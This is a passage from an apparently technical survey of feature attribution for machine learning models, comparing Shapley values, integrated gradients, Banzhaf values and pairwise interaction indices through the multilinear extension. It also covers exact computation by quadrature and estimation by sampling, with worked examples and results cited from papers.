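In 2023, Hama and colleagues compared exact Shapley values with integrated gradients on an extension of the same truth table that takes less compute. Every input is binary, so the problem of continuous features doesn't arise.

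Cohort Shapley explains a prediction using only records in the data. For a set of features $S$, it averages the predictions of all records that resemble the target record in every feature in $S$. This is the average over all records when $S$ is empty, and usually the target's own prediction when $S$ contains every feature. The method never runs the model on an artificial mixture of two records, and it doesn't need access to the model.

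To use integrated gradients, Hama and colleagues let each switch $z_j$ vary from 0 to 1. Each record gets a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the switches for its dissimilar features turn on:

$$v(z) = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\,w_i(z)}{\sum_i w_i(z)}, \qquad w_i(z) = \prod_{j \in J_i}(1 - z_j),$$

where $J_i$ is the set of features in which record $i$ differs from the target. The top and bottom of the fraction are both multilinear, but the fraction itself generally isn't. It matches the cohort averages at every vertex and costs far less to evaluate than the multilinear extension.

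Suppose there are two features and three records. The target has an output of 1. A second record differs from it in feature 1 only, a third differs in both features, and both have an output of 0. Then

$$v(z) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-z_1) + (1-z_1)(1-z_2)}.$$

The exact Shapley values are 0.583 for feature 1 and 0.083 for feature 2. Integrated gradients on $v$ gives 0.535 and 0.132, which have the same total and ranking, but feature 2's attribution is more than 50% larger than its Shapley value.

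On the collision data, Hama and colleagues scored exact cohort Shapley and its integrated-gradients approximation by how quickly the cohort average moved. The exact version scored 10.213 for insertion and 9.176 for deletion, and the approximation scored about 4% to 5% lower, at 9.726 and 8.835. When they instead scored the same attributions by changing the model's inputs, the approximation scored higher, with 6.077 against 5.807 for insertion and 6.176 against 5.884 for deletion. An approximation can therefore outscore the exact values, which is another reason not to treat these scores as a measure of accuracy.

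Hama and colleagues also argue that the approximation should improve with more features. If there are many more features than the logarithm of the number of records, and each record differs from the target in a fixed share of the features, the denominator is close to 1 over almost the whole cube, so the function is nearly multilinear there.

But this argument is about volume, and integrated gradients uses only the diagonal. At the start of the diagonal, every record has a weight of 1, so the denominator equals the number of records. By the time the denominator has fallen close to 1, the average is already close to the target's own prediction. Most of the change we want to divide among the inputs therefore happens on the part of the diagonal where the function isn't nearly multilinear.

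The largest test by Hama and colleagues has 1,024 binary features, which record whether a molecule contains certain fragments. The task is to explain how readily each of 2,000 molecules dissolves in fat rather than water. Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute with so many features, so the team compared the approximation with estimates from random sampling.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per molecule |
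|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 2,049 samples | 0.052 | 0.063 | 0.5 |
| Sampling, 500,000 samples | 0.149 | 0.179 | 74.5 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 0.318 | 0.637 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients ranks the features much better than sampling does, in a fraction of the time. Without exact Shapley values, though, we can't tell how close its attributions are to them. The comparison also omits casting. Hama and colleagues write that they could not compute ordinary integrated gradients because all the features are binary, which seems inconsistent with their earlier casting of the 36 binary features of the Bangalore houses.

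## Other attributions obtained from derivatives of the same polynomial

The Shapley value averages the gradient of the multilinear extension $g$ along the diagonal of the cube. Taking the gradient at a single point gives other attributions.

At $(t,\dots,t)$, the derivative with respect to input $i$ is the average effect of switching on $i$ when each other input is on with probability $t$. At the explained input, $t$ is 1 and all the other inputs are certainly on, so the derivative is the drop in output when we remove input $i$ alone. At the centre of the cube, $t$ is 1/2 and all combinations of the other inputs are equally likely. The gradient there is the Banzhaf value, as *Energy-Based Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) shows:

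$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains, the Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every set $S$, while the Shapley value averages over the orders in which features can be added.

For the running example, $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3$, the gradient at the centre equals the Shapley values, $(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The two agree whenever no interaction involves more than two inputs, because each derivative is then linear along the diagonal and its value at the midpoint equals its average. They differ for $x_1x_2x_3$, whose derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2x_3$, or $t^2$ on the diagonal.

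| Where we take the derivative | Attribution | Each input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At (1,1,1) | Removal of one feature | 1 | 3 |
| At the centre | Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Averaged along the diagonal | Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 |

The output rises by 1 from baseline to explained input, so only the Shapley value satisfies completeness. The totals for the other attributions move further from 1 as the interaction includes more inputs. For a product of ten inputs, the removal effects add up to 10 and the Banzhaf values to about 0.02. Removing any one input reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each removal effect is 1. The Banzhaf value averages an input's effect over random on/off settings of the other nine, and the input has an effect only when all nine are on, which has probability 1/512.

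The errors can also have the opposite sign. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three inputs are on, so that $g = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_1x_2x_3$. Removing one input from (1,1,1) still leaves two, so all three removal effects are 0. The Banzhaf values are 1/2 each and add up to 3/2.

Removal effects are still useful because computing them takes only $n+1$ model outputs, and each effect gives the change in output from deleting that feature alone.

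### Reasons to use the Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value is also the average of the gradient over the whole cube, because the average of a multilinear function over the cube equals its value at the centre. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* interprets this average in terms of unknown probabilities. If each input is on independently with an unknown probability, it is natural to average over all possible probabilities. The result is the Banzhaf value if each input has its own probability, and the Shapley value if all inputs share the same one.

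Both values also come from fitting an additive function to the truth table. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that least squares with equal weight on every vertex gives the Banzhaf values as slopes. The Shapley values need different weights, which are infinite at the baseline and the explained input, so the fit must be exact at those two vertices. For $x_1x_2x_3$, the equal-weight fit is

$$-\tfrac14 + \tfrac14(x_1+x_2+x_3),$$

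with a mean squared error of 1/16. The Shapley fit, $\tfrac13(x_1+x_2+x_3)$, has an error of 5/24, more than three times as large. So the Banzhaf value gives a better additive summary of the whole truth table, and the Shapley value gives one that accounts exactly for the difference we set out to explain.

Another advantage of the Banzhaf value is that when we merge two features, for example by masking a whole word instead of its two tokens separately, the merged feature's value is the sum of the two original ones. To see this, write the extension as $g = A + Bx_1 + Cx_2 + Dx_1x_2$, where $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ depend only on the other inputs. If a single switch $y$ controls both features, the extension becomes $A + (B+C+D)y$, with derivative $B+C+D$. The two separate derivatives add up to $B + C + D(x_1+x_2)$. The two expressions are equal when $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, which holds at the centre of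 the cube, where the derivatives are the Banzhaf values. *Faith-Shap* calls this property 2-efficiency. The Shapley value lacks it. For example, in $x_1x_2x_3$ the first two inputs have a combined Shapley value of 2/3, but merging them lowers it to 1/2.

### Curved paths and orders of switching

We can also integrate the gradient along a curve. Let $\gamma(t)$ be a smooth path from $(0,\dots,0)$ to $(1,\dots,1)$ on which no coordinate ever decreases. The attribution of input $i$ is

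$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

By the chain rule, these attributions satisfy completeness for any path. Sun and Sundararajan show that on a multilinear function, every path method gives each input an average of its marginal effects over the orders in which the inputs can be switched. They find this somewhat surprising, because a path runs through infinitely many fractional points, while the average uses only the function's values at the vertices.

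The earlier argument from random arrival times explains the result. The arrival times are no longer uniform. Input $i$ arrives by time $t$ with probability $\gamma_i(t)$, independently of the others, which is a valid distribution because $\gamma_i$ rises from 0 to 1. Its arrival time has density $\gamma_i'(t)$, so the integral is again the expected change in output when input $i$ arrives. The arrival times determine the order of the inputs, so the path determines the probability of each order.

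Some mixtures of orders need more than one path. Suppose we want the order 1, 2, 3 half the time and 3, 2, 1 the other half. Input 2 must arrive second, so inputs 1 and 3 must each arrive before it half the time. But if their arrival times are independent, both will sometimes arrive before it.

For $x_1x_2$ and the path $(t^{w_1}, t^{w_2})$ with positive $w_1$ and $w_2$, the first input gets

$$\int_0^1 t^{w_2}\,w_1t^{w_1-1}\,dt = \frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2}.$$

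This is the probability that input 1 arrives last, which is when the product changes from 0 to 1. With weights 3 and 1, the attributions are 3/4 and 1/4. In a larger product, each member likewise gets its weight divided by the total weight of the members, so

$$\phi_i^w = \sum_{S \ni i} a(S)\,\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}.$$

Game theorists call this the weighted Shapley value. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. In the running example, weights of 2, 1 and 1 change the attributions from $(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ to $(\tfrac43,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$.

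A larger weight doesn't always give an input more credit. An input with a larger weight tends to arrive later, which increases its credit only if the last arrival completes a combination that the output needs. If the output is 1 when at least one of two inputs is on, the first to arrive gets all the credit. With weights 3 and 1, the input with weight 3 arrives first with probability 1/4, so its average credit is 1/4.

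Casting can apply such weights without anyone choosing them. If a network computes $x_1^3x_2$, feeding it fractions and integrating its gradient along the straight line gives the same attributions as integrating the gradient of $x_1x_2$ along $(t^3,t)$. The proportional split that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn found for products of powers is therefore a weighted Shapley value whose weights are the exponents.

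### Symmetry and the straight line

Sun and Sundararajan see no reason in advance to treat the inputs differently. Sundararajan and Najmi's version of the Symmetry axiom requires two inputs to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the function's value and the two inputs have equal values at each endpoint. Any path method that satisfies this axiom must divide every product equally among the inputs in it, so it gives the Shapley value on the extension.

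A path doesn't have to be straight to give the same attributions as the diagonal. If we plot $x_1$ horizontally and $x_2$ vertically, the attribution to $x_1$ for $x_1x_2$ is the area under the path. The S-shaped curve $(t,\,3t^2-2t^3)$ has an area of 1/2 under it, as the diagonal does, so the two paths give the same attributions for every multilinear function of two inputs. With three inputs, the attributions can differ. Along $(t,\,3t^2-2t^3,\,t)$, the attributions for $x_1x_2x_3$ are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, while the diagonal gives each input 1/3.

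Symmetry singles out the straight line only if we also require it for functions that aren't multilinear. Sun and Sundararajan point out that the difference between two path methods is an integral of the mixed second derivative over the region between the paths. For a multilinear function of two inputs, this derivative is constant, so only the area matters. For other functions, it can vary across the square. If a path leaves the diagonal anywhere, we can construct a symmetric function whose mixed derivative is positive in the gap between the path and the diagonal and in the gap's mirror image, and zero elsewhere. The diagonal gives the two inputs equal attributions on this function, but the bent path doesn't. The straight line is therefore the only single path that gives equal attributions on every such function.

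### Interactions between pairs

Single-input attributions don't identify which inputs interact. For example, the running example has the same Shapley values as the additive function $x_1 + \tfrac12x_2 + \tfrac12x_3$. The mixed second derivative $\partial^2 g/\partial x_i\partial x_j$ distinguishes the two functions, because it is the average amount by which switching on $j$ changes the effect of switching on $i$. As with single-input attributions, we have to choose the point at which to evaluate the derivative.

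Averaging it evenly along the diagonal gives the Shapley interaction index:

$$I_{ij} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

For $x_1x_2x_3$, the mixed derivative with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $x_3$, so the index is the integral of $t$ from 0 to 1, which is 1/2. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes the same index using random orders. We merge $i$ and $j$ into one player, put the players in a random order, and average the interaction between $i$ and $j$ given the players before the merged one. The index also equals the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always on minus its Shapley value when $j$ is always off. In the example, these are 1/2 and 0.

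The problem is that the indices don't add up to anything useful. In a product of $n$ inputs, each pair gets $1/(n-1)$, so the pairs alone add up to $n/2$, although the output never exceeds 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed the Shapley-Taylor index to restore completeness. At order two, it gives attributions to single inputs and to pairs. We can derive it from the Shapley value by integrating by parts:

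$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(0,\dots,0) + \sum_{j \neq i} \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

The first term is the effect of switching on $i$ alone, and the index gives this to the single input. Each integral appears once in the formula for $\phi_i$ and once in the formula for $\phi_j$, so the pair gets twice the integral:

$$T_{ij} = \int_0^1 2(1-t)\,\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

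Summing the formula for $\phi_i$ over all inputs shows that the single effects and the pair indices add up to the full difference in output. Dhamdhere and colleagues identify this sum as a Taylor series of the extension, cut off at second order with a remainder. If $i$ and $j$ arrive at independent uniform times, the weight $2(1-t)$ is the probability density of the earlier arrival time. The pair index is therefore the expected interaction given the inputs that arrive before both $i$ and $j$, which is how Dhamdhere and colleagues define it.

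For $x_1x_2x_3$, each pair gets $\int_0^1 2(1-t)t\,dt = \tfrac13$ and each single input gets 0, for a total of 1. In any one order of adding the inputs, the last two get all the credit as a pair. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that completeness still holds if we average over orders that aren't equally likely, as in a weighted Shapley value, because the total is correct in every order.

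The Shapley-Taylor index follows from an extra axiom called interaction distribution. If the output changes only when all the inputs in some set are on, smaller groups within that set receive no credit unless they have the maximum size we allow. If that maximum is two, the credit for a three-way interaction goes entirely to its pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the pair terms then mix pair interactions with larger ones.

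*Faith-Shap* criticises this rule with an example of 11 people working on a task. One person alone produces nothing. A group of two or more produces one unit per person, minus a loss of $p$ for each pair. When $p = 0.1$, the whole group produces 5.5. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each person 0 and each of the 55 pairs +0.1, although every pair adds a loss. When $p = 0.2$, the group's total and every Shapley-Taylor index are 0. *Faith-Shap* proposes an index of the same name, which fits a function of single inputs and pairs to the truth table, with exact agreement at the baseline and the explained input. When $p = 0.1$, it gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, much closer to the 1 per person and −0.1 per pair used to generate the outputs.

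At second order, the Faith-Shap pair index is also a diagonal integral of the mixed derivative, with weight $6t(1-t)$. It gives more weight to the middle of the path, while the Shapley-Taylor index gives more to the start. The Banzhaf interaction index takes the mixed derivative at the centre only. Here are all four for $x_1x_2x_3$, with the single-input terms that go with them:

| Index | Weight along the diagonal | Each pair | Each single input | Total |
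|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | $1$ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | $2(1-t)$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | $6t(1-t)$ | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | all at $t=\tfrac12$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 9/4 |

*SHAP-IQ* (2023) describes n-Shapley values, another way to restore completeness. For pairs, this method keeps the Shapley interaction indices and subtracts half of each from the Shapley values of the two inputs. In this example it gives −1/6 for each input and 1/2 for each pair, the same as Faith-Shap.

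The single-input Faith-Shap term is −1/6, even though switching on an input never lowers this output. The term makes sense only as part of the fitted function, which misses the true output by 1/6 at every vertex with one or two inputs on. The Shapley-Taylor terms, added up in the same way, give the right output when one input is on but overshoot by 1/3 when two are. So the Faith-Shap terms approximate the truth table better, but the Shapley-Taylor single terms are easier to interpret, because each is the effect of switching on one input while the others are off.

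When no interaction is larger than a pair, the pair indices are the same for every choice of weight. In the running example, all four indices are 1 for the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(1,3)$ and 0 for $(2,3)$. Heidari and Rabusseau calculate the Shapley interaction index from the same fitted polynomial as the Shapley values.

### Integrated Hessians

In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) instead score pairs of inputs by applying integrated gradients twice. The integrated gradients attribution of input $i$ is itself a function of the full input vector being explained, so a second application can divide it among the inputs. Input $j$'s share of input $i$'s attribution is the entry $\Gamma_{ij}$ of a matrix.

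For $x_1x_2$ with baseline (0,0), integrated gradients attributes $\tfrac12x_1x_2$ to each input. Applying integrated gradients again to this attribution at (1,1) gives 1/4 to each input, so $\Gamma_{11}$, $\Gamma_{12}$, $\Gamma_{21}$ and $\Gamma_{22}$ are all 1/4. More generally, a product of $m$ inputs gives 1/$m^2$ to each of the $m^2$ entries for its members. In $x_1x_2x_3$, the two entries for any pair of different inputs therefore sum to 2/9.

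For two different inputs, the entry is again a diagonal integral on the extension:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \int_0^1 (-t\ln t)\,\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

The logarithm appears because the method evaluates the derivative at the product of two independent uniform numbers. Even with both entries counted, the weights add up to only 1/2, compared with 1 for the four indices in the table above. The self-terms $\Gamma_{ii}$ and $\Gamma_{jj}$ receive the other half of any interaction that involves only $i$ and $j$.

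Janizek and colleagues give several reasons for this design. The whole table sums to the difference in output, and each row sums to that input's integrated gradients attribution, so the interactions break down the attributions. They interpret an input's self-term as its main effect after subtracting its interactions with the other inputs. If an input has no interactions, its self-term equals its attribution. The method works on any network that can be differentiated twice, and the number of derivative evaluations grows with the square of the number of inputs, whereas exact Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices need exponentially many model runs.

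They illustrate the method on a network trained to compute XOR, which is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. At (1,1), both inputs have an attribution of 0, as they do at the baseline. The table distinguishes the two cases because its self-terms are 5.48 and its interactions are −5.48 at (1,1). This is a good reason to look at pairs, but the other pair indices would also distinguish the cases.

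The main objection is to calling the self-terms main effects. In $x_1x_2$, neither input changes the output alone, but each has a self-term of 1/4. The interaction distribution axiom rules out such an assignment. A self-term can also be 0 when the input does have an effect alone. In $x_1x_2 - \tfrac14x_1 - \tfrac14x_2$, both self-terms are 0, although switching on either input alone lowers the output by 1/4. A reader of the table would wrongly conclude that the inputs matter only in combination.

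Janizek and colleagues reply that each method has a property the other lacks. In their view, the Shapley-Taylor index provides no link between interactions and Shapley values, and which property matters more is subjective. For pairs, however, the formula we obtained by integrating by parts does link them, because it shows that an input's Shapley value is its effect alone plus half of each of its Shapley-Taylor pair indices. We can put the effects alone on the diagonal of a table and half of each pair index in the two matching entries. For $x_1x_2$, the diagonal entries are 0 and the other two are 1/2. The rows of the table add up to the Shapley values, as they do for Integrated Hessians on the extension, but the table doesn't credit a pure interaction to single inputs.

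Speed is also no reason to prefer one table over the other on the extension, because both use the same second derivatives along the same diagonal, with different weights. Integrated Hessians is faster when we apply it to the original network, but then it depends on the network's behaviour at fractional inputs. The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero everywhere except at the kinks, so Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, before computing the table.

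In the running example, as the smooth approximation approaches ReLU, the entry for $x_2$ and $x_3$ tends to about 0.087 for network A and about 0.061 for network B. But these two features never interact on binary inputs, and the same entry computed on the extension is exactly 0. The spurious interaction appears because both features feed into the same ReLU, which bends partway along the diagonal.

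The published tests don't resolve the disagreement over self-terms. Janizek and colleagues generated data with ten continuous features and labels built from 20 pairwise interactions, then replaced the interactions that each method ranked highest with noise and retrained the network. Integrated Hessians did about as well as both Shapley-based indices and better than the faster heuristic methods. The test uses only the ranking of pairs, so it doesn't evaluate the self-terms. In the version where each interaction is a simple product of two features, Integrated Hessians and the two Shapley-based indices would rank the pairs identically if calculated exactly, because the mixed derivative is constant and the methods differ only by a common factor.

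## Computing the attributions by enumeration, quadrature and sampling

Computing the multilinear extension at a single point inside the cube can require the model's output at all $2^n$ vertices. That means 65,536 runs of the network for 16 inputs and about $10^{12}$ for 40, which would take about 13 days at a million runs per second. Each new house or molecule would need its own truth table. Integrated gradients on the original network needs only one gradient per step, regardless of the number of inputs.

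Enumeration works well when few inputs differ between the baseline and the explained input. For a small network, it is often practical up to about 20 differing inputs, which takes about a million runs. Once we have run the network at every vertex, we can compute the Shapley values, the Banzhaf values and all the pair indices from the same outputs, because each is a weighted sum over the truth table.

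### Why there is no general shortcut

If we can run the network but can't look inside it, we have to evaluate it at every vertex to compute the Shapley attributions exactly. Every vertex has a nonzero weight in the Shapley formula, so a different output at a vertex we skipped would change the attributions.

Knowing the network's weights doesn't help in general. Pollmann and Staudacher (2026), in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, recall that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute for general games. Roughly, this means that a fast algorithm for them would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

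A network with two ReLU units is already hard. Take positive whole numbers $w_1,\dots,w_m$ and ask whether some of them add up to exactly $q$. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard. Give the network one binary input $x_j$ for each number and one extra input $y$, and let

$$s = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_mx_m + y, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(s-q) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-q-1).$$

Since $s$ is a whole number, $f$ is 0 when $s$ is at most $q$ and 1 when $s$ is larger. Switching on $y$ therefore changes the output only if the numbers already switched on add up to exactly $q$. The change is never negative, so the Shapley value of $y$ is positive if such a selection exists and 0 otherwise. A fast method for computing exact Shapley values for ReLU networks could therefore be used to solve subset sum.

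This argument does not rule out good approximations. With 40 numbers, the Shapley value of $y$ can be as small as $2 \times 10^{-13}$, and readers of an attribution do not need to distinguish that from 0.

For some models, the attributions are easy to compute exactly. In a decision tree, an input reaches a leaf only if certain features are 1 and certain others are 0. Each leaf therefore adds one product of factors $x_i$ and $1-x_i$ to the extension, and we can integrate these products one by one. Liu and colleagues mention TreeSHAP, which is efficient on tree models but doesn't work on neural networks. The two-unit network is also easy if its weights are small whole numbers, because we can count the subsets by size and sum without listing them.

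### Exact integration along the diagonal

The Shapley value is the integral of $\partial g/\partial x_i$ along the diagonal. Quadrature replaces an integral with a weighted sum of the integrand's values at a few points, called nodes. For most functions the sum only approximates the integral, but here it can be exact because the derivative on the diagonal is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n-1$.

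Gauss–Legendre quadrature chooses its nodes and weights so that $m$ nodes integrate every polynomial up to degree $2m-1$ exactly. We need $2m-1 \ge n-1$, so $n/2$ nodes, rounded up, are enough. Three inputs need two nodes, at $t \approx 0.211$ and $t \approx 0.789$, each with weight 1/2. For $x_1x_2x_3$ the derivative is $t^2$, and the rule gives

$$\tfrac12(0.0447 + 0.6220) = \tfrac13,$$

which is the Shapley value. If no interaction involves more than $k$ inputs, the degree is at most $k-1$ and $k/2$ nodes are enough. In the running example $k$ is 2, so the single node at the centre gives the exact answer.

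Heidari and Rabusseau use the same fact, but they evaluate the derivative at $n$ or more Chebyshev nodes, which are denser near the two ends of the interval, and solve a linear system for the polynomial's coefficients. They then divide the coefficient of $t^k$ by $k+1$ and sum the results to get the integral. Gauss–Legendre quadrature needs about half as many nodes and no linear system.

Neither rule reduces the number of network runs on its own. The derivative at each node is an average over all $2^{n-1}$ subsets of the other inputs, and once we have the outputs for those subsets we could use the Shapley formula directly. Exact quadrature saves work only if we can evaluate the derivative quickly, for example with the products from a tree or the fitted polynomial that Heidari and Rabusseau use. Otherwise we have to estimate the average at each node by sampling.

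### Numerical integration on a ReLU network

No fixed number of quadrature nodes gives an exact integral for every original network. Along the path, the gradient of a ReLU network is constant except at kinks, where it jumps, and the number of kinks depends on the network and its inputs.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm, ExactLine, that locates the kinks one layer at a time. Between two neighbouring kinks, the input to every unit in the next layer changes linearly along the path, so the algorithm can easily solve for any point where it crosses zero. It adds these points to the list of kinks and moves on to the next layer. After the last layer, it multiplies the gradient in each piece by the length of the piece and adds up the results, which gives exact integrated gradients.

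They used this to test the usual approximation, a sum over evenly spaced points starting at the baseline, on three networks that classify small photographs from CIFAR-10. The usual advice is to add points until the attributions sum to roughly the difference in output. With that many points, the attributions were off by 24% to 45% on average.

| Network | Error of the usual sum | Points for 5% error, usual sum | Points for 5% error, trapezoidal rule | Gradients for the exact answer |
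|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 137 | 92 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 24% | 150 | 92 | 3,579 |
| Large | 45% | 269 | 223 | 14,065 |

The point counts exclude images that needed more than 1,000 points. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the trapezoidal rule, which gives the first and last points half weight, although it did worse than the usual sum on some images.

The sum of the attributions is a poor check on their accuracy because errors in different inputs can cancel. The function $x_1 + 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - |2x_1-1|)$, from the comparison of the two methods, has kinks at $t = \tfrac13$ and $t = \tfrac12$ on the path from (0,0) to (1,1). With seven evenly spaced points from $t=0$ to $t=\tfrac67$, the gradient is (1, 0) at three points, (4, 1.5) at one and (−2, 1.5) at three. The average is $(\tfrac17, \tfrac67)$. Its components sum to exactly 1, the correct total, but the true integrated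 gradients are (0, 1).

ExactLine removes the integration error but not the dependence on fractional inputs, so networks A and B still get different attributions.

### Estimating the average by sampling

The extension is an average over random vertices, so we can estimate its derivative without visiting them all. For input $i$:

1. Draw $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Switch on each other input independently with probability $t$.
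3. Run the model with input $i$ off and again with it on, and record the change in output.
4. Repeat, and average the changes.

The expected change is the diagonal integral of $\partial g/\partial x_i$, which equals the Shapley value, so the estimate is unbiased. *DU-Shapley* uses this estimator as a baseline for dividing credit among datasets.

Pollmann and Staudacher save runs by sharing each draw among all the inputs. They draw one vertex, run the model there, and then run it with each input flipped in turn. This gives one marginal effect per input for $n+1$ runs instead of $2n$. Here are four draws for the running example:

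| $t$ | Vertex drawn | Effect of $x_1$ | Effect of $x_2$ | Effect of $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | (0,1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | (0,1,1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | (1,1,1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The exact values are $(1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The estimates add up to 1.75 instead of 2, so completeness holds only on average. The draws took 16 runs, while the truth table has only eight entries, so sampling makes sense only with many more inputs.

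The variance of the estimate for input $i$ after $\tau$ draws is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Bigl(\sum_{S \not\ni i} w(S)\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]^2 - \phi_i^2\Bigr),$$

where $w(S)$ is the Shapley weight. In the running example, the effect of $x_1$ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, so its variance per draw is 2/3. A standard error of 0.01 takes about 6,700 draws. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula except through the marginal effects, so a model with 40 inputs and similarly variable effects would need about the same number of draws. Each would cost 41 runs, for a total of about 270,000 instead of $10^{12}$.

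An older method, permutation sampling, draws a random order and switches on the inputs one by one. This also gives one marginal effect per input for $n+1$ runs, and the effects add up to the full difference in output in every order. Sampling the multilinear extension with independent random values of $t$ draws each subset $S$ with the same probability $w(S)$ as permutation sampling, so each input's estimate has the same variance and accuracy under both methods.

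### Fixed and stratified values of $t$

We can do better by spacing the values of $t$ evenly, so that no part of the diagonal goes unsampled by chance. In Owen sampling, Okhrati and Lipani use a grid of values from 0 to 1, draw two subsets at each value, and average the results with equal weights.

Pollmann and Staudacher prove that this makes the estimate biased. Their example is a function that equals 1 when at least two of three inputs are on. Each Shapley value is 1/3 and the derivative on the diagonal is $2t(1-t)$. On the grid 0, 1/2, 1 the derivative is 0, 1/2 and 0, which averages to 1/6. Drawing more subsets at the same three points makes the estimate converge to 1/6 instead of 1/3.

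The bias comes from the integration rule, so a better rule reduces or removes it:

| Rule | Values of $t$ | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/6 |
| Trapezoidal | 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/4 |
| Simpson's | 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/3 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 0.211, 0.789 | 1/3 |

Simpson's rule gives the endpoints a weight of 1 and the inner points alternating weights of 4 and 2. It is exact up to degree three, which is enough here but not for larger interactions. Gauss–Legendre quadrature with at least $n/2$ nodes and sampled subsets gives an unbiased estimate for any model. The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) mentions an implementation that uses the trapezoidal rule. Pollmann and Staudacher suspect that this implementation is biased, and the table shows that it is.

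The bias hardly matters with a fine grid. For the same function and 1,000 equally weighted points, the bias is about −0.0003, while the random error from two draws at each point is about 0.01. In Pollmann and Staudacher's experiments, the biased grid could do better than unbiased random values of $t$, probably because spacing the points evenly lowers the variance.

Dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections and drawing one random $t$ from each gives an unbiased estimate, and its variance in the paper's tests looks very similar to that of the fixed grid.

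The multilinear extension suggests how to distribute the samples, but Pollmann and Staudacher's preferred method draws subsets directly, without using $t$. Every subset size has the same total Shapley weight, so the method samples each size equally often, averages the marginal effects within each size, and then averages over the sizes. Pollmann and Staudacher show that its variance is never higher than when the interval for $t$ is divided into sections, assuming that every size gets close to its expected share of draws. They report that it beats the earlier multilinear samplers on practical problems, including explanations of real models.

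### Okhrati and Lipani's experiment

Okhrati and Lipani (2020) believed their sampling algorithm was the first to be derived from the multilinear extension, and they tested it on neural networks. One network predicted whether credit-card customers would default. They kept only the first 15 of the data's 23 features so that they could calculate exact Shapley values. The network had two hidden layers, with 13 and 9 units, and was 82% accurate. They set missing features to 0.

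Each method was used to explain 50 predictions, with 2,000 draws per prediction. The halved version of Owen sampling pairs every subset with its complement, which contains exactly the other features, so a draw at $t$ also gives a draw at $1-t$.

| Method | Mean squared error ($\times 10^{-6}$) | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.558 | 3.0 ms |
| Owen sampling | 0.318 | 1.0 ms |
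| Halved Owen sampling | 0.121 | 1.0 ms |

Owen sampling reduces the error by 43%, and the halved version reduces it by 78%. Choosing $t$ at random would give the same variance as permutation sampling, so the 43% reduction presumably comes from spacing the values of $t$ evenly, and the further reduction from the pairs. The times depend on the code and hardware, as Okhrati and Lipani acknowledge.

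This test used nearly as many runs as an exact calculation would need. At 16 runs per draw, 2,000 draws take 32,000 runs, and the full truth table for 15 features has 32,768 entries. The experiment compares the sampling methods fairly, but it doesn't show that they can replace an exact calculation with far fewer runs.

A second network classified handwritten digits from 784 pixels, which is far too many to compute exact values, so Okhrati and Lipani compared how much the estimates varied as the number of samples grew. The estimates from Owen sampling again varied less. This comparison can't detect bias, since an estimate can converge quickly to the wrong value.

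### Errors at equal numbers of runs

The number of model runs is a better measure of cost than running time, because it doesn't depend on the code. Each draw takes about $n+1$ runs in all the methods below, so we can compare them by their variance multiplied by the number of draws:

| Method | Running example, $x_1$ | Running example, $x_2$ | $x_1x_2x_3$, each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders, or random $t$ | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2/9 |
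| Equal draws for each subset size | 0 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Complementary pairs | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |

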